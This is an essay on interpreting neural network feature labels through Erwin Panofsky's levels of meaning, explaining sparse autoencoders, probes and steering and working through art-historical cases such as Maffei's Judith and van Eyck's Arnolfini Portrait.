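# Surface, conventional and contextual meaning in the labels given to neural network features

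## Three levels of meaning, and what a feature label is

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how trained neural networks work on the inside. Its researchers look for features, which are parts of a network that respond to something recognisable, and give them short labels such as "eye", "reasoning", "grief" or "deception". The same label can describe very different responses. A feature labelled "grief" may respond mainly to the word "grief". It may respond to mourning customs, such as wearing black or sending condolences, or to a character's grief in a story where neither the word nor the customs appear. Art historians face a similar problem with pictures, in which a wheel may be only a wheel or may stand for Saint Catherine. The best-known method for resolving it comes from Erwin Panofsky's *Meaning in the Visual Arts* (1955).

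### The man who raises his hat

The German art historian Panofsky (1892–1968) began with an everyday scene in which an acquaintance greets him in the street by lifting his hat. In purely formal terms, only some details change within a pattern of colours, lines and volumes. An onlooker who sees a gentleman lifting a hat has already gone beyond form and grasped what Panofsky called the factual meaning. The onlooker may also notice from the man's manner whether he is in a good temper and whether he is friendly, which is the expressional meaning. Grasping the expressional meaning takes some sensitivity, but like the factual meaning it requires only everyday familiarity with people and things, so Panofsky grouped both as primary or natural meaning.

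Recognizing the lifted hat as a greeting requires knowing a Western custom. Panofsky traced it to the armed men of the Middle Ages, who took off their helmets to show that they came in peace and trusted others to do the same. An ancient Greek would see the man, the hat and the good temper, but wouldn't know that the gesture was polite. Panofsky called the greeting the secondary or conventional meaning. The man intends this meaning, since he would have no reason to lift his hat unless he knew what the gesture meant.

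An experienced observer can also use the gesture to learn about the man's period, nationality, class and education, and his own way of looking at the world. This requires combining the raised hat with many other observations of the man and general knowledge of his time. Panofsky called what the observer learns this way intrinsic meaning, or content. The man intends to greet an acquaintance and isn't trying to show his upbringing, so Panofsky placed intrinsic meaning above the reach of conscious will, much as he placed expressional meaning beneath it.

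The same levels apply to pictures. The viewer first lists the motifs, which are the things the lines and colours represent, such as people, animals, tools, a mournful pose or a homely room. This list is a pre-iconographical description. Iconography then identifies the subjects that the motifs stand for by convention. A man with a knife is Saint Bartholomew, a woman holding a peach is a personification of truthfulness, and a group at a dinner table in a certain arrangement is the Last Supper. These identifications depend on the pre-iconographical description being correct. As Panofsky remarked, if the knife turns out to be a corkscrew, the man is not Saint Bartholomew. Each identification also implies that the artist meant to represent that subject. Landscapes and still lifes usually have no conventional subject, so the interpreter goes straight from motifs to intrinsic meaning.

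Iconology is Panofsky's name for interpreting a work as evidence of the culture and outlook that produced it. Saying that Leonardo's fresco shows thirteen men at a table, and that they are at the Last Supper, describes the fresco. An iconological reading treats it as a document of Leonardo's personality, or of the Italian High Renaissance, and so as a symptom of something that should also appear in many other places. Panofsky's fuller example is the Nativity. In the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, painters often stopped showing the Virgin reclining on a bed or couch, as was traditional, and showed her kneeling in adoration before the Child. The composition changed, roughly, from a rectangle to a triangle, and the new theme was one that religious authors such as Saint Bridget had already described. Panofsky saw both changes as expressing a new emotional attitude peculiar to the later Middle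 Ages.

Lorenz, in *Ancient Mythological Images and their Interpretation*, traces Panofsky's scheme from a German article of 1932, whose three levels were phenomenal meaning, meaning dependent on content, and documentary meaning. The English version of 1939, the introduction to *Studies in Iconology*, kept the three levels and toned down the philosophy. Panofsky did not use the word "iconology" until the 1955 text, where it replaced his earlier term for one of the levels, iconographical interpretation "in the deeper sense".

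### A check for each level

Each level requires a different kind of knowledge. Panofsky argued that even extensive knowledge does not guarantee a correct result, so he paired each kind with a check from history.

| Level of meaning | What the interpreter needs | What corrects the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Primary or natural: objects, events, expressions | Practical experience | History of style: how artists of different periods used forms to show objects and events |
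| Secondary or conventional: stories, allegories, symbols | Knowledge of themes from written sources or oral tradition | History of types: how artists of different periods used objects and events to show themes |
| Intrinsic: the work as a symptom | "Synthetic intuition", which varies with the interpreter's psychology and worldview | History of cultural symptoms: how people of different periods expressed general tendencies of mind through themes |

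Even a plain description has to be checked against knowledge of style. In Rogier van der Weyden's painting of the Three Magi in Berlin, a small child appears in the sky, and the viewer takes him for an apparition. His golden halo isn't evidence of this, because painters gave similar halos to the real infant in Nativity scenes. His pose would suit a child sitting on a pillow, and Panofsky thought it highly probable that Rogier worked from a drawing of such a child. The only good reason for calling him an apparition is that nothing holds him up. But in a miniature from around 1000, in the Gospels of Otto III, the whole city of Nain also hangs in empty space, and the painter intended no miracle, because empty space in that period served as an abstract background. Viewers distinguish the two cases by applying what they know about the two styles, but they do it in a fraction of a second and believe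 they are simply seeing the difference.

Lorenz shows that Panofsky made this point in his 1932 article with an ancient example. Lucian, a learned writer of the second century AD, described a copy of a painting that Zeuxis had made about six centuries earlier, and could not tell whether one figure stood further back or on higher ground. Panofsky concluded that there is no pure description, free of any knowledge of how a period represented things.

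At the level of intrinsic meaning, the interpreter relies on a faculty that Panofsky compared to a diagnostician's. He admitted that it might be better developed in a gifted layman than in a scholar, and for that reason he thought the check mattered most at this level. The historian has to compare the supposed meaning of a work with that of as many related documents as possible, including political, poetic, religious and philosophical ones.

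This is circular, because historians build the history of style from interpretations of single works and then use it to correct interpretations of single works. Panofsky accepted the circularity but denied that it was vicious. An observation counts as a fact once it fits a series of similar observations. If a new observation does not fit, and nobody can find a mistake in it, historians have to revise their account of the series.

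Panofsky may not always have followed his own rules. Baroncini, Daquino and Tomasi (2023), in *Are domain-specific theoretical approaches valuable for the application of new computational methods?*, encoded published interpretations of about 400 artworks, most of them Panofsky's, as structured data. Only 53% of the works had an entry at all three levels. When a work had an entry at only one level, it was usually the iconological one (68% of such cases), which gives the reader the cultural diagnosis without the description it rests on. Only 27% of the interpretations cited any evidence. Panofsky may well have done the earlier steps without publishing them, and the dataset covers only a selection of his books. Even so, the figures suggest that a practised interpreter can easily reach the most ambitious level without showing the earlier steps.

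### Judith or Salome

Panofsky demonstrates a check with a picture by Francesco Maffei, a seventeenth-century Venetian painter. It shows a young woman holding a sword and a dish with a man's severed head on it. An art historian had published it as Salome with the head of John the Baptist.

Two women in the Bible are candidates. Salome received the Baptist's head on a dish, but she did not behead him herself, so her story does not explain the sword. Judith beheaded the general Holofernes herself, which explains the sword, but in the text his head goes into a sack. A scholar with only the written sources could not decide between them, and reading more of the same texts would not help.

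Panofsky looked for paintings earlier than Maffei's that gave Judith a dish or Salome a sword. He counted only those in which some further sign, such as Judith's maid or Salome's parents, put the woman's identity beyond question. He found no Salome with a sword, but he did find several sixteenth-century paintings of Judith with a dish, from Germany and northern Italy. He concluded that Maffei's woman is Judith.

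He also explained why the borrowing had gone in only one direction. The sword was an honourable attribute, which Judith shared with many martyrs and with virtues such as Justice and Fortitude, so it would have been improper to give it to Salome. The Baptist's head on a dish, however, had become a devotional image separate from Salome's story in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries. It was popular in the north and in northern Italy, and people came to associate severed heads firmly with dishes. A painter of Judith could therefore replace the sack with a dish fairly easily.

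The argument depends on the maid and the parents. They identify the woman without any help from the sword or the dish, so Panofsky can check which of those objects appear with each woman. Existing titles would have misled him. One of his examples, ascribed to the painter Romanino, hung in the Berlin museum under the title "Salome" even though it shows a maid, a sleeping soldier and a view of Jerusalem. Anyone who sorted pictures by catalogue entry would have filed it with the Salomes and missed an example of the type in question, Judith with a dish.

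This is still an argument from frequency, with a handful of pictures on one side and none on the other. Maffei could have been the first to give Salome a sword, and Panofsky had no letter or contract to rule that out. He had a record of usage and a plausible account of how the usage arose. That is the right sort of evidence for conventional meaning, because a convention consists in what people regularly do with a sign.

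### Intended and unintended meaning

In Panofsky's scheme, the artist's intention enters at the second level, conventional meaning, since Maffei must have meant to paint either Judith or Salome. The artist need not have intended the values that iconology uncovers at the third level. Panofsky writes that they are "often unknown to the artist himself" and may even contradict what he was trying to express.

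This leaves no place for some intended meanings. If a painter chooses a story in order to recommend a virtue, the virtue is more than the picture's subject, but it isn't an involuntary symptom, because the painter intended it. In *Panofsky and ICONCLASS*, van Straten (1986) proposed four levels instead of three and tried them out on Vermeer's *Woman Holding a Balance*. The scheme keeps the description of objects and the identification of subjects, then divides the rest into further meanings that the artist added deliberately and influences of the surrounding culture that entered the work unintentionally. The art historian Rudolf Wittkower made a similar division, though for him the unintended part expresses the artist's character. In *Modelling Art Interpretation and Meaning*, Baroncini, Daquino and Tomasi (2021) compare van Straten's scheme with Panofsky's and several others.

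Baroncini and colleagues illustrate the division with the suicide of Lucretia, a story from Roman legend. Lucretia is the subject, and she traditionally symbolises moral virtue. Their example of unintended meaning is Domenico Ghirlandaio's frescoes in the Sassetti Chapel in Florence, where members of the Medici family appear in a sacred scene. The historian Aby Warburg connected those portraits with the Florentine habit of offering likenesses as votive gifts. Baroncini and colleagues concede that in practice an interpreter cannot always tell the deliberate meaning from the cultural one. The difference still matters because the two require different evidence. A patron's letter could establish what a painter intended but would do little to show what the painting unintentionally reveals about its period.

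Three terms adapted from these schemes apply to both pictures and networks. Surface meaning is what an observer can identify from form and everyday familiarity alone, such as a word, a shape or an ordinary object. Conventional meaning is what a form stands for by a shared custom that people have to learn. Contextual meaning is what something means in a particular use. It can be intended by the maker or revealed unintentionally, and a claim about it has to specify which. Contextual meaning is thus wider than Panofsky's intrinsic meaning and can concern a single occasion. If a man insults a rival by lifting his hat with exaggerated courtesy, the surface meaning is a man lifting a hat, the conventional meaning is a greeting, and the intended contextual meaning is an insult. The unintended contextual meaning might be that he belongs to a class whose members insult each other this way.

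### Features, neurons, autoencoders, probes and steering

A neural network turns its input, such as text or an image, into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer to produce an output. The list at any one layer is the network's activation there, written h, with entries h₁ to h_d. A neuron, in the simplest sense, is one position in the list, and its activity is the number in that position. A feature is whatever part of this internal activity researchers treat as one item and try to name.

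Early work on image networks suggested that the neuron was the natural thing to label, because single neurons seemed to encode attributes such as "red" or "vertical edge" (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, 2025). As networks grew larger and more complex, researchers began to doubt this neat match between neurons and attributes. Many now suppose that networks hold features in superposition, with each feature spread across many neurons as a direction in the space of possible activations. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore hold more features than it has neurons, though the features interfere with one another somewhat. If v is a direction of length one and h is the list of activations on a given input, the strength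 of the feature on that input is v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_dh_d, usually written v·h.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding such directions. It is a small, separate network that learns to rewrite h as a combination of a few active features out of many. In a common version it first computes a much longer list f = ReLU(Wh + b), where W and b are numbers that it learns and ReLU replaces every negative result with zero. It then rebuilds the original as ĥ = Df + c, where D and c are learned as well. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

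‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction. The right-hand term penalises activity in f, with weight λ, so that most of f stays at zero for any one input. Each position in f is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D gives its direction. The autoencoder is trained without labels. After training, people or a language model examine the inputs that activate a candidate feature and propose a label for it.

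The researcher chooses how many units the autoencoder has, which affects what features there are to label. With more units, one broad feature may break into several narrower ones (feature splitting). Williams and colleagues observe that researchers have no principled basis for preferring one level of detail to another, and they doubt that a network has a single true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and control for a given purpose. On that view, two labels of different breadth could both be good.

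A probe works in the opposite order, starting from the label. The researcher collects inputs already labelled one way or the other, such as true and false sentences, records the activation h for each, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. A typical probe computes a probability p = σ(w·h + b), where w and b are learned and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activation contains information that separates the groups, but the network may not use that information. Williams and colleagues recount that the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this objection to probes for truth. They found that existing probes generalised poorly, and argued that a state which merely carries information about truth is not a belief unless it drives the system's behaviour in the appropriate way.

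Steering tests whether a feature has effects. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation vector h with h + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. A negative α weakens the feature. If the output changes consistently, the direction plays some causal part in producing it, or at least can when steered. The label may still be wrong. For example, steering along a direction labelled "greeting" might make a language model write "hello" more often, but this could happen whether the direction represents the word "hello" or the act of greeting.

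### The carrier and what it carries

Researchers use the word "feature" both for a part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and for a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. Williams and colleagues separate these senses with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The vehicle of a representation is the internal item that carries the content, and the content is the external thing or condition represented. In this report, "feature" always means the vehicle, and a feature's label is a hypothesis about its content.

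Good evidence that a feature is real doesn't necessarily support its label. An SAE may isolate a direction cleanly, and steering may show that the direction affects the model's behavior, but the label may still describe something broader or narrower than what the direction tracks.

Philosophers disagree about what fixes the content of a representation. Williams and colleagues ask what makes an internal state represent cats, rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things". It might be the inputs that trigger the state, the behaviour it leads to, the training examples, or its relations to other internal states. Each answer calls for different experiments. A researcher who looks only at inputs will compare how the state responds to photographs of cats and of cat-shaped cushions. One who thinks behaviour matters will intervene on the state and see whether the model then treats something as a cat.

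Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who tries to turn theories of this kind into rules for choosing probes and interventions. One established technique repeatedly removes from the activation whatever a probe can use to read a property. Harding argues that researchers cannot use it to distinguish the property they had in mind from others that happen to occur with it. Much as with Maffei's sword and dish, two hypotheses fit the same observations, and more observations of the same kind will not show which is correct.

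### Three claims that a label can make

Panofsky wrote about painters and their public, and applying his levels to feature labels is an analogy that no one in either field has tested. An invented language model feature labelled "greeting" illustrates how the analogy would work.

Read as a claim about surface meaning, the label means that the feature detects certain words or ordinary events. The most modest version of this claim is that the feature detects a cue, which is a specific word, phrase or visual mark that usually accompanies a concept but can appear without it. A feature that responds to the string "hello" will respond to a letter that opens with "hello", but also to a spelling lesson and to the practice program that prints "Hello, world". Detecting a cue falls below even the lowest of Panofsky's levels. He thought that seeing a gentleman lift a hat already involved grasping meaning,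 and that only the shifting pattern of colours and lines came before it. Surface meaning as defined above covers both cases, so a surface label should specify whether the feature recognises a thing or only a mark that tends to go with it.

If the label concerns conventional meaning, it describes the feature as tracking what various forms stand for by custom. A greeting feature, for example, should respond to "good morning", a bow and a raised hat when they are used as greetings, even though they have almost no words or shapes in common. It should not respond when a man lifts his hat to wipe his forehead.

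A contextual label is a stronger claim still. For it to be correct, the feature would have to track what words or gestures mean on a particular occasion. It would have to distinguish a sincere welcome from the rival's mocking one, even though both men make the same movement under the same custom. It would also have to detect the welcome when a host silently moves a chair closer to the fire.

The analogy is weakest on intention. A painter who paints Judith means to depict her, but features form during training, and nobody gives them a meaning. When a model reads a text, the relevant intention is normally that of the text's author or of a character in it. When the model produces text, a contextual label may seem to attribute an intention to the model, and Williams and colleagues describe it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have intentions. A label such as "greeting"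 doesn't specify whose intention it concerns. The feature might respond to greetings in a novel and have nothing to do with whether the model is greeting its user.

### An early comparison with image networks

The art historian Emily Spratt applied Panofsky's levels of meaning to neural networks some years before the current work on labelled features. *Dream Formulations and Deep Neural Networks* (Spratt, 2018) examines two programs for inspecting image networks. DeepDream, which Google released in 2015, generates pictures that exaggerate what a network responds to. Grad-CAM, from Georgia Tech, highlights the areas of an image that contribute most to the network's answer. Spratt concluded that the best image systems of the time worked mostly at Panofsky's pre-iconographical level.

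Some of the evidence suggests a lower level of meaning. Google's engineers reported a network that appeared to recognise dumbbells correctly but generated pictures of them with a weightlifter's arm attached. The training photographs had so often shown an arm holding the dumbbell that the network treated the arm as part of the object. Its correct answers had hidden that it was relying partly on the arm as a cue.

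Spratt also ran several images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art through a public demonstration of Grad-CAM. The program labelled El Greco's *Christ Healing the Blind* a carousel, a thirteenth-century icon of the Madonna and Child a book jacket, and some late antique parchment with Greek writing a honeycomb. It captioned Alfred Stieglitz's 1918 photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe, whose hands clutch her collar, as a man holding a cell phone. Spratt attributed these errors to the training data, since the program treated every image as a photograph of the contemporary world. In Panofsky's terms, its training supplied a great deal of practical experience but no history of style to correct it.

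The exercise could not show whether a network can recognize conventional meaning. The classifier chose answers such as "honeycomb" and "book jacket" from a standard list of a thousand everyday categories that contains no saints or scenes from the Bible, so it could not name the Madonna even if something inside it distinguished her from other women. Spratt tried only a few pictures, and she examined the responses of whole networks without testing the label of any single unit. She also did not compare pictures that differed only in an attribute, such as the same woman with and without a sword.

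## The Arnolfini Portrait: when is an object in a picture a symbol?

Panofsky's most famous interpretation concerns a picture with no subject from the Bible or legend. Jan van Eyck's double portrait of 1434, now in the National Gallery in London, shows a man in a fur-edged robe and a woman in a green gown standing in a room. His left hand holds her right, and he raises his other hand. A small dog stands at their feet. One candle burns in the chandelier, although daylight fills the room, and a pair of wooden clogs lies at the lower left. A red bed, a chair topped by a small carved saint, and a convex mirror are behind the couple. The mirror reflects their backs and two more people facing them, and its frame is decorated with ten scenes from the Passion and Resurrection of Christ. Van Eyck wrote "Jan van Eyck was here" in Latin above the mirror.

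Viewers have made mistakes even in describing what the portrait shows. A Spanish royal inventory of 1700 lists a pregnant German lady who seems to be getting married at night. The mention of night is presumably due to the candle. Hall (1997, first published 1994) points out in *The Arnolfini Betrothal* that van Eyck gave the virgin martyr Saint Catherine the same rounded figure, and that other Netherlandish artists drew brides and the Virgin that way. Knowing the style is enough to correct the mistake about pregnancy, but not to tell whether the dog, the candle and the shoes are symbols.

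### A marriage certificate in paint

In *Jan van Eyck's Arnolfini Portrait*, Panofsky (1934) argued that the picture records a wedding and served as a "pictorial marriage certificate". He identified the couple as Giovanni Arnolfini, a merchant from Lucca living in Bruges, and Jeanne de Cename, or Giovanna Cenami. Until 1563 the Catholic Church recognised a marriage that two people contracted without a priest or witness, if they expressed their consent in words and actions. Such marriages were hard to prove. For example, a Nuremberg patrician named Sigmund Stromer claimed that a young woman had secretly married him by joining hands, but she denied it and the bishop of Bamberg found the marriage unproved. Arnolfini and his bride had no relatives in Bruges, so they had reason to want a witness, and Panofsky read the inscription as van Eyck's testimony.

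Panofsky also had to explain a written source. In the 1560s the Flemish writer Marcus van Vaernewyck, who had never seen the picture, described it as showing a man and a woman "married by Fides", Latin for faith. Later writers turned Fides into a woman performing the ceremony. Panofsky suggested that van Vaernewyck had misunderstood a Latin letter in which *per fidem* was a legal phrase for a marital oath, and in particular for joining hands. The suggestion is ingenious, but Panofsky had no such letter and made up its Latin wording himself.

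Once Panofsky had read the scene as a wedding, he could explain the objects in the room. He reasoned that the candle had to belong to the ceremony because it gives no useful light. People swore oaths over candles and carried them at weddings, and he took this one as a sign of God's all-seeing wisdom. The saint carved on the chair is Margaret, whom pregnant women invoked. He called the candle and the carving attributes of a nuptial chamber, as a club is an attribute of Hercules. He was more tentative about the dog and the pattens. He thought a medieval viewer would have known the dog as a symbol of faith, and that the pattens would "probably" have recalled God's command to Moses to take off his shoes on holy ground.

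Van Eyck painted all these things as ordinary furnishings, and in that sense they were disguised. In 1934 Panofsky would not "dare to assert" that viewers were supposed to notice such meanings consciously. By the time of his book *Early Netherlandish Painting* (1953), he had made disguised symbolism a principle, and wrote that all the objects in the room had symbolic significance.

### The wrong hand

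Couples joined right hands at a wedding, but the man in the portrait uses his left. Panofsky admitted that this broke with the ritual and with every other picture of a marriage ceremony. He thought van Eyck wanted a symmetrical group and no arm crossing the man's body. He may be right, but he was accounting for a detail that didn't fit his reading, and nothing else in the picture supports his explanation.

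Hall thinks the portrait shows a betrothal rather than a marriage, and that the position of the hands fits a betrothal. Medieval church law distinguished marriage from betrothal, which was only a promise to marry that the parties could dissolve for many reasons. Legal and literary texts describe people confirming betrothals by touching or striking hands, but do not specify which hands. An inventory of 1523–24 describes the couple in the portrait as "touching the hand of one another", and a French comedy of the late sixteenth century uses almost the same phrase for a woman's consent to her engagement. The man's raised right hand is the northern European form of a solemn oath, so he has only his left hand free for the woman.

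Hall's closest parallel comes from two illustrated manuscripts of Boccaccio's *Decameron*, one made shortly before 1419 and the other between about 1430 and the 1440s. In one story, a king and queen find a husband, Perdicone, for Lisa, an apothecary's daughter. The illustrators show Perdicone raising his right hand and taking Lisa's right hand with his left, as the man does in the portrait.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. Panofsky's pictures of Judith with a dish also contained a maid or some other sign that identified her independently of the dish. Here the independent evidence is Boccaccio's text, in which Perdicone marries Lisa on the spot with a ring. Hall argues that the illustrators adapted the Italian wedding for northern readers by turning it into a betrothal. In the older manuscript, however, the king is still holding the ring, so a defender of Panofsky could cite the miniature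 as the left-handed wedding that Panofsky had been unable to find. The later manuscript supports Hall, because its illustrators did distinguish between the two gestures. When they show a church wedding, a cleric joins the couple's right hands.

The claim that the painting served as a marriage certificate has held up less well than the claim that it shows a wedding. Hall reproduces a Flemish betrothal contract from 1463, which a notary dated to the day and filled with the terms of the dowry. Van Eyck was not a notary, and he gives only the year. Rich families would not have relied on a painting in place of a contract, just as the parties to a modern business deal would not rely on a photograph of themselves.

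Panofsky and Hall both misidentified the couple. In 1997 the historian Jacques Paviot published evidence that this Arnolfini married Giovanna Cenami in 1447, thirteen years after the date on the panel and six years after van Eyck's death. Panofsky's argument could therefore no longer rely on a bride whose family lived in Paris, and Hall's could no longer treat the portrait as celebrating an alliance between two merchant houses. Hall's account of the gestures is unaffected, since it does not depend on who the couple were. Binstock (2017), in *Why Was Jan van Eyck here?*, favours the same Arnolfini with an earlier wife called Helene. He also revives a 1972 proposal that the left hand marks a morganatic marriage, a legal union with a bride of lower rank. Scholars have now interpreted the same hand in three ways, as a sign of two different ceremonies and as artistic licence.

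### Panofsky's three questions

In the 1953 book Panofsky tried to set limits on his own method. His example was the vase of lilies in the Mérode Altarpiece, a Netherlandish Annunciation of the 1420s. Nobody could tell from that picture alone that the flowers were more than a pleasant still life. Viewers know that they stand for the Virgin's purity because hundreds of other Annunciations include them. For less obvious cases he recommended historical method "tempered, if possible, by common sense", and he posed three questions. Does the motif have this meaning in an established tradition of representation? Is the reading supported by definite texts, or by ideas that were demonstrably current and probably familiar to artists? Does it suit the artist's historical position and personal tendencies?

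Tradition and texts give some support for reading the dog as a symbol of faithfulness. Sculptors of medieval tombs often placed a dog under a wife's feet, and a fourteenth-century moral dictionary by Petrus Berchorius interprets the dog as a faithful man. But the custom was unstable. According to Panofsky's own footnote on the tombs, the animals under the feet of the dead originally represented evil that the soul had conquered. Hall traces the faithful dog to a suggestion by the French scholar Émile Mâle, who himself thought that the convention was breaking down by the fourteenth century. A stronger objection is that many dogs in pictures clearly don't symbolize faithfulness. Two fight over a bone in a miniature of the Last Supper, and another watches the martyrdom of Saint Ursula. Real dogs also turned up in unlikely places, and nuns took theirs into choir despite their bishops' objections.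 If painters put dogs almost everywhere, a dog beside a woman is poor evidence that the painter was making a statement about marriage.

Hall attributes the single candle to thrift, since candles were expensive and Netherlandish painters often show chandeliers empty or with only one. This explains why there is one candle, but not why a thrifty household would light it in daylight. Hall's account of the lily draws on Joannes Molanus, a sixteenth-century Flemish writer on religious images, who held that the lily works as a symbol because real lilies do not bloom in March, when the Annunciation took place. Hall generalises from this that people in van Eyck's time recognised symbols by their incongruity, such as a bishop carrying a tongue in forceps. A candle burning in a sunlit room is also incongruous, so it could be a symbol by Hall's own criterion, and he concedes that it may have a meaning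 still to be rediscovered. Panofsky's texts about oaths and wedding candles make his reading possible, but they are no better evidence for a wedding than for a betrothal, at which a man might also swear an oath.

Hall found that people did not remove their pattens (overshoes) for sacraments, contrary to what this reading predicts. In Rogier van der Weyden's *Seven Sacraments Altarpiece*, the bridegroom wears pattens at his wedding, and so does the godfather at the font. Duke Philip the Good of Burgundy and his courtiers wore elegant pattens indoors on formal occasions, so the man's pair probably shows his rank. Binstock replies that van Eyck placed the discarded shoes conspicuously. That is true, but visitors also take off their outdoor shoes when they enter a house.

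Panofsky added the mirror as a symbol in 1953, relying on a genuine text that van Eyck knew well but giving it a later meaning. The mirror seems to do well on his third question because van Eyck inscribed several of his Madonnas with the text, a verse from the Book of Wisdom about a "spotless mirror", which Panofsky took to mean the Virgin's purity. But the full phrase is "the spotless mirror of God's majesty", and in the 1430s it meant that the Virgin reflected God. Hall dates the mirror as an emblem of her sinlessness to the early sixteenth century, and cites a printed Book of Hours of 1505 in which the artist still had to label it.

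**Saint Margaret.** The interpretation of the carving is the most secure of all these details, because the saint has her usual dragon and the belief that she helped women in childbirth is well documented. The carving depicts a saint, just as the scenes on the mirror frame depict Christ, and neither has to be interpreted as standing for something else. This does not show that van Eyck meant her to comment on this particular couple.

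Panofsky's best evidence on the third question comes from van Eyck's religious works. In *Saint Barbara*, the tower that identifies the saint has become a convincing Gothic church with builders at work on it. Hall points out that van Eyck also identified figures openly. In the Ghent Altarpiece, Adam and Eve have their names painted above them, and in another picture Saint Donatian carries the wheel of lighted candles that identifies him but still has his name on the frame below. Both observations are correct, but Barbara's tower shows only that van Eyck could make a traditional attribute look like part of the real world. Giving an ordinary household object a meaning it did not already have is a larger step.

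### What the critics left standing

*The reality of symbols* (Bedaux, 1986) accepted much of the marriage reading but objected to the word "disguised". Bedaux linked the objects to marriage customs that van Eyck's contemporaries would have recognised, and even interpreted the man's clothes as a sign of a husband's power over his wife and duty to protect her. He also argued that naturalistic painting makes it impossible to know which objects are symbols. Binstock finds these objections contradictory, but they are compatible if a Bruges merchant could have known from custom what a modern viewer cannot learn from the picture. Binstock is more convincing when he defends Panofsky's term, since Panofsky meant that van Eyck made attributes look like furniture and never claimed that the painter was keeping secrets from his public.

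Lorne Campbell, who catalogued the picture for the National Gallery in 1998, concluded that van Eyck had made up the room. According to Binstock, Campbell noted that it has no fireplace, that the chandelier could not fit the space it seems to occupy, that the bed looks too short and that the mirror may be impossibly large. Infrared images, which reveal the drawing under the paint, show that the mirror was at first larger and octagonal, and that the chandelier was an addition. Campbell saw little sign that the portrait tells a story. Binstock disagrees about the room and thinks a couple could have lived in it.

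If Campbell is right, the picture cannot be a witness's record of what he saw. His finding also complicates Hall's explanations from daily life, because a painter who invented the room chose to put a burning candle in it, and may have done so for a reason unrelated to household economy. That reason could still have been visual. Hall thinks van Eyck placed the objects mainly to create an illusion of depth, from the clogs in front to the mirror on the far wall.

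Hall also gives the objects a conventional meaning, but it comes from social practice instead of theology. In rich houses a canopied bed stood in the main reception room as a mark of status. A writer at the Burgundian court describes one as a bed "where no one sleeps". The high-backed chair, the imported oranges and the yards of unnecessary cloth in the woman's gown also conveyed status to visitors. A foreigner who didn't know these customs would see a bedroom, as Panofsky did. Panofsky's reading still holds for the solemn oath, probably for the painter's presence as a witness, and for the general idea that these furnishings meant something to their first viewers.

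### Genre comes before symbols

Hall began with the law of marriage and betrothal because the art historian Ernst Gombrich had remarked that iconography should start with institutions before it turns to symbols. The remark is part of a wider criticism. Gombrich's 1972 collection *Symbolic Images* opens with the essay "Aims and Limits of Iconology", which begins with the winged archer on the fountain at Piccadilly Circus in London. People call the archer Eros and associate him with love and London's nightlife, but the sculptor, Alfred Gilbert, made the fountain as a memorial to the philanthropist Lord Shaftesbury and meant the archer to represent charity.

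Gombrich took the distinction between meaning and significance from the American literary critic E. D. Hirsch. The meaning of a work is what its maker intended, and its significance is the importance it takes on afterwards. Eros has acquired great significance for Londoners, but what Gilbert meant by it has not changed. An interpreter can study both, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Hirsch also held that readers have to decide what kind of work they are reading before they can interpret its parts, and Gombrich applied this to images. Knowing that the archer stands on a public memorial to a Victorian reformer rules out many things that a winged boy with a bow might mean on a bedroom ceiling or a valentine.

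The washbasin in the Mérode Altarpiece shows how much genre matters. Panofsky interpreted the basin and its hanging water vessel as an indoor version of the "well of living waters", which medieval authors used as an image of the Virgin's purity. The altarpiece depicts the Annunciation, so this reading is at least possible. But Hall found the same washing equipment, with its towel, in a Nuremberg woodcut of about 1475 by Hans Paur. The print surrounds a betrothed couple with 24 compartments of things they will need to set up house, including pots, a bed, a spinning kit and the basin, which is there for washing.

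Gombrich also criticized the habit of looking up symbols as if they were words in a code. The standard handbook of personifications, Cesare Ripa's *Iconologia* of 1593, gives Solitude a hare and a sparrow. But a hare in a painting need not mean solitude, because the animal has other properties, and an artist could equally use it for cowardice. Symbols of this kind are metaphors, and nobody can work out what a metaphor stands for without knowing its context.

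In the last footnote of his 1934 article on the portrait, Panofsky calls medieval symbols "almost always 'ambivalent'" and notes that a snake can mean evil or prudence. He also distinguished what an artist intended from what else a picture can reveal, and defined the deepest level of meaning as something the artist need not have intended. But the article blurs this distinction when it comes to disguised symbols. Panofsky credits van Eyck with choosing and placing them, but supports his readings with associations that a medieval spectator might have had. Van Eyck may have chosen the dog as a symbol of faith, in which case that meaning is intended. But if the dog only made some viewers think about faith, the association is what Hirsch calls significance, and it may tell historians about the viewers and nothing about van Eyck.

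Andersson (2024) notes in *Iconology and Semiotics* that the English word "intention" can cover a purpose the maker was unaware of or could not put into words, whereas the German *Absicht* cannot. For example, an artist may place a dog where it feels right because he has seen dogs there in many pictures. Hirsch's distinction is still useful in such a case, but a letter from the artist would not settle the matter.

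Genre also helps less with van Eyck's portrait than with most pictures, because no earlier painting survives that shows two living people in a realistic interior. Panofsky compared it with a marriage scene in a French psalter and with the stiff couples on tombs, while Hall chose betrothal miniatures. By choosing these comparisons, each had already largely decided what the portrait meant.

### Emblem books and Dutch painting

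From the late 1960s, the Dutch scholar Eddy de Jongh extended a version of Panofsky's principle to seventeenth-century scenes of daily life. Unlike Panofsky, he could draw on emblem books, which sold widely in the Dutch Republic and combined a picture of an ordinary thing with a motto and a short text explaining its moral. De Jongh matched motifs in paintings with these books and with proverbs and slang. For example, the Dutch verb for catching birds was also a vulgar word for sex, so a man who offers a woman a dead bird in a painting by Gabriel Metsu may be propositioning her. De Jongh called such pictures "seeming realism".

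Svetlana Alpers replied in *The Art of Describing* (1983) that this approach treats Dutch painting as if it were Italian. Iconology had developed through the study of pictures that illustrate stories and ideas. She argued that Dutch painters belonged to a culture that acquired knowledge by looking, and that their work was closer to maps, lenses and Kepler's study of the eye. In her view, the point of their pictures was the careful record of surfaces, not a moral hidden beneath it.

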